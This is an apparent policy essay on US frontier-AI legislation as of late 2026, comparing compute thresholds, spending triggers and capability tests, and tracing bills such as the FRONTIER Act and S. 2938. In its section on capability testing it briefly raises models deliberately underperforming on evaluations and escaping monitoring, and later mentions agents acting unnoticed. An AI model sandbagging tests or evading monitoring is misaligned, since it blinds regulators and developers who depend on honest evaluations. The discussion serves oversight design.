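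If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers a company's largest models, but it no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would be a frontier developer because of Fable, and would have to publish a report when it released a new Fable model. It could release an Opus model without a report, and its safety framework would not have to cover Opus. If even Fable 5 used fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill's emergency procedure would not have applied to the Commerce Department's action in June.

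Nesov also gives a reason not to dismiss the threshold yet. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the latest methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors. The most dangerous abilities may appear first in models of that size. But lawmakers would have little time, since another threefold gain in efficiency would allow a model the size of the lean model to match Fable 5.

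These guesses also suggest that the threshold would be hard to enforce. Nesov had previously estimated that training an Opus 4 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, about four times the new guess. If a close observer can be wrong by that much, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model is above or below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's release report does not have to include training compute, and the Under Secretary has no subpoena power, so a developer that put its model just below the threshold would largely be left to judge for itself whether that was right.

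### A threshold that officials could only raise

Of the three bills that use 10^26, only the FRONTIER Act would let an official change the number without Congress. The Under Secretary would have to set the threshold where it best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk", taking account of better algorithms. But if tests showed that the lean model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the Under Secretary could leave the threshold where it is but not lower it.

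The effect grows quickly. The next table shows the training compute and cost needed to match the large model in later years, with chip prices held constant. It uses the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI's slower 2024 estimate, in which the compute needed halves every eight months.

| Years after the large model | At sixfold a year | Cost | Halving every eight months | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
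| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $140 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | $18 million |
| 3 | 4.7 × 10^23 | $650,000 | 4.5 × 10^24 | $6 million |

If the bill became law in March 2027, the Under Secretary could wait until March 2029 to first review the threshold. A developer might by then match the large model for $4 million to $18 million. Both rates are averages, and a company that doesn't know the latest methods would pay more. But even at the slower rate, a company could match the large model with an eighth of the threshold by that date.

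As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations in March 2029 would be as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier, and every weaker model would be exempt. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would raise that 2027 equivalent tenfold, to 3.6 × 10^28.

One argument for the raise-only rule is that small companies can be sure a regulator won't extend the law to them later. Another is that some dangers shrink as defenders get better tools. A hacker who uses a 2027 model in 2029, for example, will be attacking software that stronger models have already searched for flaws. The second argument is weaker for biology, because hospitals and vaccine factories don't improve sixfold each year.

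Lowering the threshold automatically would create a different problem. To keep covering the large model's level of ability, the threshold would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 within three years at the faster rate, and the law would then reach university laboratories and small start-ups. A single compute threshold can identify either the few leading developers or a fixed level of danger, but not both for long. The FRONTIER Act instructs the Under Secretary to target a fixed level of danger, but the power it grants is suited only to identifying the leading developers.

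### Spending and revenue

A June 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of defining the models. It argues that rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date and would be hard for a regulator to update. Risk also depends on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and on the computing power used to run the model. The lean model might outperform the large model if its developer let it work on a problem for ten times as long, and a count of training operations would not reveal that.

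The FRONTIER Act could adopt this approach by covering a company that spends enough, even if it doesn't meet the compute test. Both developers would then be in the top tier. The bill would still need to limit this rule to companies that build general-purpose models, or it might cover a carmaker that spent billions on self-driving software.

A spending trigger would be hard for the leading developers to avoid. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on development, training, security and evaluation but does not mention serving customers. The same chips can be used for development and for serving customers, so a company would have some freedom in dividing the cost. Even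 if only a quarter of Anthropic's spending counted as development, the company would reach the top tier's $10 billion threshold within a year.

Evasion would be easier for a company near the threshold. The lean model's training run costs $47 million, less than 5 percent of the $1 billion that puts a developer in the middle tier. Salaries and failed experiments usually cost far more than the final run, but a company that started with someone else's open-weight model could avoid much of that expense. Investors could also divide work among ventures that the bill does not count as affiliates. Revenue is even easier to keep low because a developer can delay selling anything, as King assumes in his objection to the FRONTIER Act.

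A money trigger therefore works best for duties that concern the company, such as protecting model weights and supervising internal use. It works badly for deciding which models need a weapons test, because it could cover dozens of harmless models from a rich company and miss a dangerous one from a poor company.

### Measuring what a model can do

A test of ability is attractive mainly because it would give the same result for the large and lean models. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary of an expert report for the state, explains that fixed thresholds can be both too narrow and too broad. A small model that helps design malware would deserve scrutiny, while a larger one used only for business analytics might not. The expert report also proposes considering who has access to a model and how it behaves when testers attack it.

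Such a law depends on tests that work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, warned in a request for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them. A flawed test matters more in a trigger than in a study program, because it would exempt a dangerous model from every duty in the law, while under S. 2938 it would give Congress a misleading report.

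A developer could also influence its own test results. It could test the model without the tools that customers will have, give it too little time, or ask each question only once. It could train the model to refuse questions about weapons and report the refusals as inability. A model might also deliberately do badly without anyone at the company knowing. Because a model can be tested only after at least some training, a trigger based on test results cannot by itself impose duties before training starts.

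OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, is harder to fake by refusing questions because it depends on the base model, before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone, since much of AI's contribution to research seems to come from efficiency gains. The lean model would probably score about as well as the large one if its developer had found a better pretraining method.

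If the saving came from reinforcement learning instead, perplexity would not show it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, which had much more training in reasoning, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit set between those two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The figures are rough, because the companies measure prediction on different data and the index combines results from different test settings, but it is hard to attribute a 12-point reversal to those differences alone.

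Anthropic would combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems is already done by AI. Outside evaluators with access to the company's internal processes would take part. This approach would be harder to game than any single number, but it would give officials and companies more to dispute.

### A low threshold with a test behind it

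Congress could use compute only to decide who must be tested. A developer that exceeded 10^25 operations would report its count and let outsiders run a short, standard set of tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control. A high score would trigger heavier duties, such as continuing assessment by an IVO. The largest companies would have company-wide duties based on their spending, regardless of their scores.

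The large and lean models would both be tested and get the same result. The developer of a harmless model that size would have to do some paperwork and perhaps wait a few days, which is tolerable after a training run that cost at least $14 million. Outsiders would have to run the tests with the tools customers would have, and repeat some of them after release, because developers would have a strong incentive to get low scores.

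Even this threshold would go out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of performance fell sixfold each year, a developer could match the large model with fewer than 10^25 operations after about 15 months. Officials would need the power to lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act does not give them. Companies and Congress might accept that power more readily if exceeding the threshold led only to a short test.

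## How far the bills got, and what the next Congress inherits

Congress has not yet had to choose between these triggers, because none of the proposals compared above appears to have reached a committee vote. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow by mid-September 2026. Those that would test, license or halt frontier models got no further than committee.

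| Proposal | Sponsors | Party balance | Furthest stage | Where the text or idea went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | 2 senators | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Published outline | Separate bills on some narrower ideas |
| Romney bill (2024) | 5 senators | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | Senate committee | None known |
| S. 2938 (2025) | 3 senators | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Senate committee | Title VI of Blackburn's draft |
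| Data center moratorium (2026) | 1 senator, 10 representatives | 1 independent, 10 Democrats | Committees in both chambers | None known |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 6 representatives | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Two House committees | A revised version from Trahan |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | None | None | Private circulation in Congress | None known |
| Superintelligence ban (2026) | Led by Sanders and Casar | Independent and Democrat | Introduction | Casar's plan for a narrower bill |

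The counts for S. 2938 and the moratorium date from June, so more members may have signed on since.

Having sponsors from both parties made little difference. The FRONTIER Act stopped at the same stage as the moratorium, which had no Republican sponsor. Two milder measures, neither of which imposes safety duties on frontier developers, went further in the same year. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law. The CAISI bill is the more useful comparison with the FRONTIER Act, because Obernolte led both bills and the Science Committee received both.

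Timing explains part of the difference. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July, shortly before the August recess. Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, Solender reported. That left only a few working weeks. The short calendar doesn't explain why S. 2938 hasn't advanced, since Cruz's committee has had it for 14 months.

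The provision to write CAISI into law has moved most easily from bill to bill. The June draft took its version from the Future of AI Innovation Act, under which a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems, as DLA Piper explains. Voluntary testing is easy to add to a larger bill because it requires nothing of companies.

### The White House and binding rules

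In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a minimally burdensome national standard that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". States could keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children, and decide where data centers go. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

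Several Democratic leaders objected that the plan contained too little federal regulation to fill the gap it would leave (Whitford 2026). That week Michael Kratsios, who was to help lead the negotiations for the White House, conceded that "we have a big challenge ahead of us", but he still expected a deal before the next Congress (quoted in Office of Rep. Lieu's *Tech* (2026)).

Trump's position hardened in September, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed fears about their companies' products. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) noted that his resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

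The administration has intervened more than this language suggests. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which shows that officials will stop a model when they want to, and it has pressed developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December. But the June executive order is voluntary, and most models have reached the public without any known federal objection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

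A statute would define what companies must do and what officials must prove. At present the White House can press one company, leave another alone and change its mind without asking Congress. Its reluctance to give up that freedom may be as large an obstacle to a testing or licensing law as its dislike of regulation.

The Republican committee chairs gave the administration little reason to compromise. Guthrie's committee spent its time on milder energy bills, and Cruz preferred his own text to S. 2938. But binding duties entered the Senate talks in September. The negotiators' draft included a duty of care for AI companies as well as the power to block unsafe models, Stan reported. Such a duty generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a company that doesn't can be liable even if it broke no specific rule.

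### Preemption without federal duties

The Republican leadership's most persistent AI project was to limit state regulation. In 2025 Cruz's committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, without imposing federal duties on developers in exchange. It put the moratorium in a budget bill that could pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions with no real budgetary purpose from such bills. To satisfy the rule, the committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of grants from a federal broadband program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

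Supporters tried again that November to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, this time with Trump's endorsement. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged Democratic colleagues in a letter to commit to opposing the bill (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025). Republicans then removed the provision (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft a federal framework that would replace them. Obernolte took the order as a request for Congress "to get our act together and to help them on the preemption piece", according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, and the task force needs a legal ground for each challenge.

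Later proposals to Congress were better. The June 2026 draft paired preemption with federal duties, but it still divided Democrats, and a leading House Democrat undercut it, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act then narrowed the preemption.

Much of the industry wants preemption of state AI laws more than anything else from Congress, so members who want federal duties have good reason to withhold it until they get those duties in return. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, companies would have had much less reason to accept any federal rules.

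The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 doesn't appear to contain a testing or licensing requirement for frontier developers. On 3 December, Congress was still negotiating over AI in the bill, specifically whether to tighten controls on chip exports, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). A testing or licensing requirement could still be added until both chambers pass a final text.

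### New bills at the end of 2026

Members put forward stronger bills in the last weeks of the 119th Congress than in most of the two years before. These bills have almost no chance of passing before 3 January, but they give Democrats finished text to start from in the next Congress.

Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Outsiders would check the companies' work, and the government could stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a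 floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees that would handle it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, in the first week of December. It would require developers of advanced models to get federal approval before releasing them. Unlike the superintelligence ban, it lets Congress consider that requirement on its own merits. It also revives the objections to licensing, especially the lack of an agreed safety test.

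Trahan released her revision of the FRONTIER Act at about the same time. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a large change for the FRONTIER Act, because preemption was the main reason safety groups withheld support in July. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, with states free to add to them. All three bills are now much closer to that request than the July text was.

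Dropping preemption also removes the reason many Republicans and companies had to accept a federal law. Without it, companies would have to follow new federal rules on top of those in California, New York and Illinois. Sponsors might attract Democrats with the new version and then have to restore some preemption to get Trump's signature.

A narrower bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Solender reported that Lieu was promoting the bill again after the warnings from company employees. A switch is useful only if someone notices the danger while the model is still on computers that the company controls. In July, for example, a switch would have done little until OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

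### What Democratic control changes

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. The old bills will have expired, but sponsors can reintroduce them within days. The change in committee chairs matters more, because Democrats will decide which bills get a markup.

Frank Pallone is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle most of these proposals. His stated plans have focused on data centers, and he has held a moratorium in reserve as a threat. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has favored voluntary standards from CAISI. Neither record gives reason to expect quick action on licensing. However, Jim McGovern, who is in line to chair the House Rules Committee, supports the moratorium. His committee sets the terms on which most major bills reach the floor, though it usually follows the party leadership's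 wishes.

During the contest to lead Senate Democrats, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had just won re-election, wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. The letter calls for a robust system of third-party evaluation and measures against cyber and biological risks, and asks senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Hickenlooper had earlier compared the regulation he wanted for frontier models to that of nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026). Both comparisons suggest a requirement for official permission, but his letter does not ask for one.

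Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). The published account does not make clear whether a bad evaluation could stop a release, the question that separates S. 2938 from a licensing law.

Three Democrats also want new committees. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in the Senate, Van Hollen a joint committee of both chambers, and Lieu a bipartisan select committee in the House. These could build expertise and draw attention to AI. But a select committee often can only investigate and recommend unless its chamber gives it power over legislation, so the bills might still have to pass through Commerce or Energy and Commerce. A new committee could also delay the bills if members decided to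 wait for its report.

Other Democrats have narrower plans, such as Casar's short bill. Greg Landsman of Ohio plans one "mega" data center bill that combines proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Saxena reported on 3 December. Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) had reported that the party was preparing many bills on AI systems and data centers. Too many competing bills can be a problem, because floor time is short and members who want regulation may disagree on which kind.

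Public opinion will push lawmakers to agree on something. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans wanted the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That figure is less useful for choosing a bill, since "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concluded that AI had decided few races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

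### The votes Democrats would still need

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republican votes to end debate. Getting those votes looks attainable for a moderate testing bill, since Hawley and Blackburn sponsored one. It would be much harder for a moratorium or a ban on superintelligence, neither of which is known to have a Republican sponsor.

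The need for Trump's signature is the larger obstacle. The new Congress ends on 3 January 2029 and his term ends on 20 January, so any bill still pending would expire before the next president took office. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need 11 Republican votes.

Without him, Democrats can still hold committee hearings and subpoena company records, including records of accidents with unreleased models. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) predicts that AI hearings and subpoenas will be prominent in the new Congress. An investigation could produce the public evidence that the FRONTIER Act's incident reports and S. 2938's tests were supposed to provide, although it cannot stop a model.

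They could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants or that Republicans are unwilling to abandon, most obviously the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties. But Republicans voted for that override to protect military pay and programs, and many would probably want to remove a frontier AI provision before the bill reached Trump.
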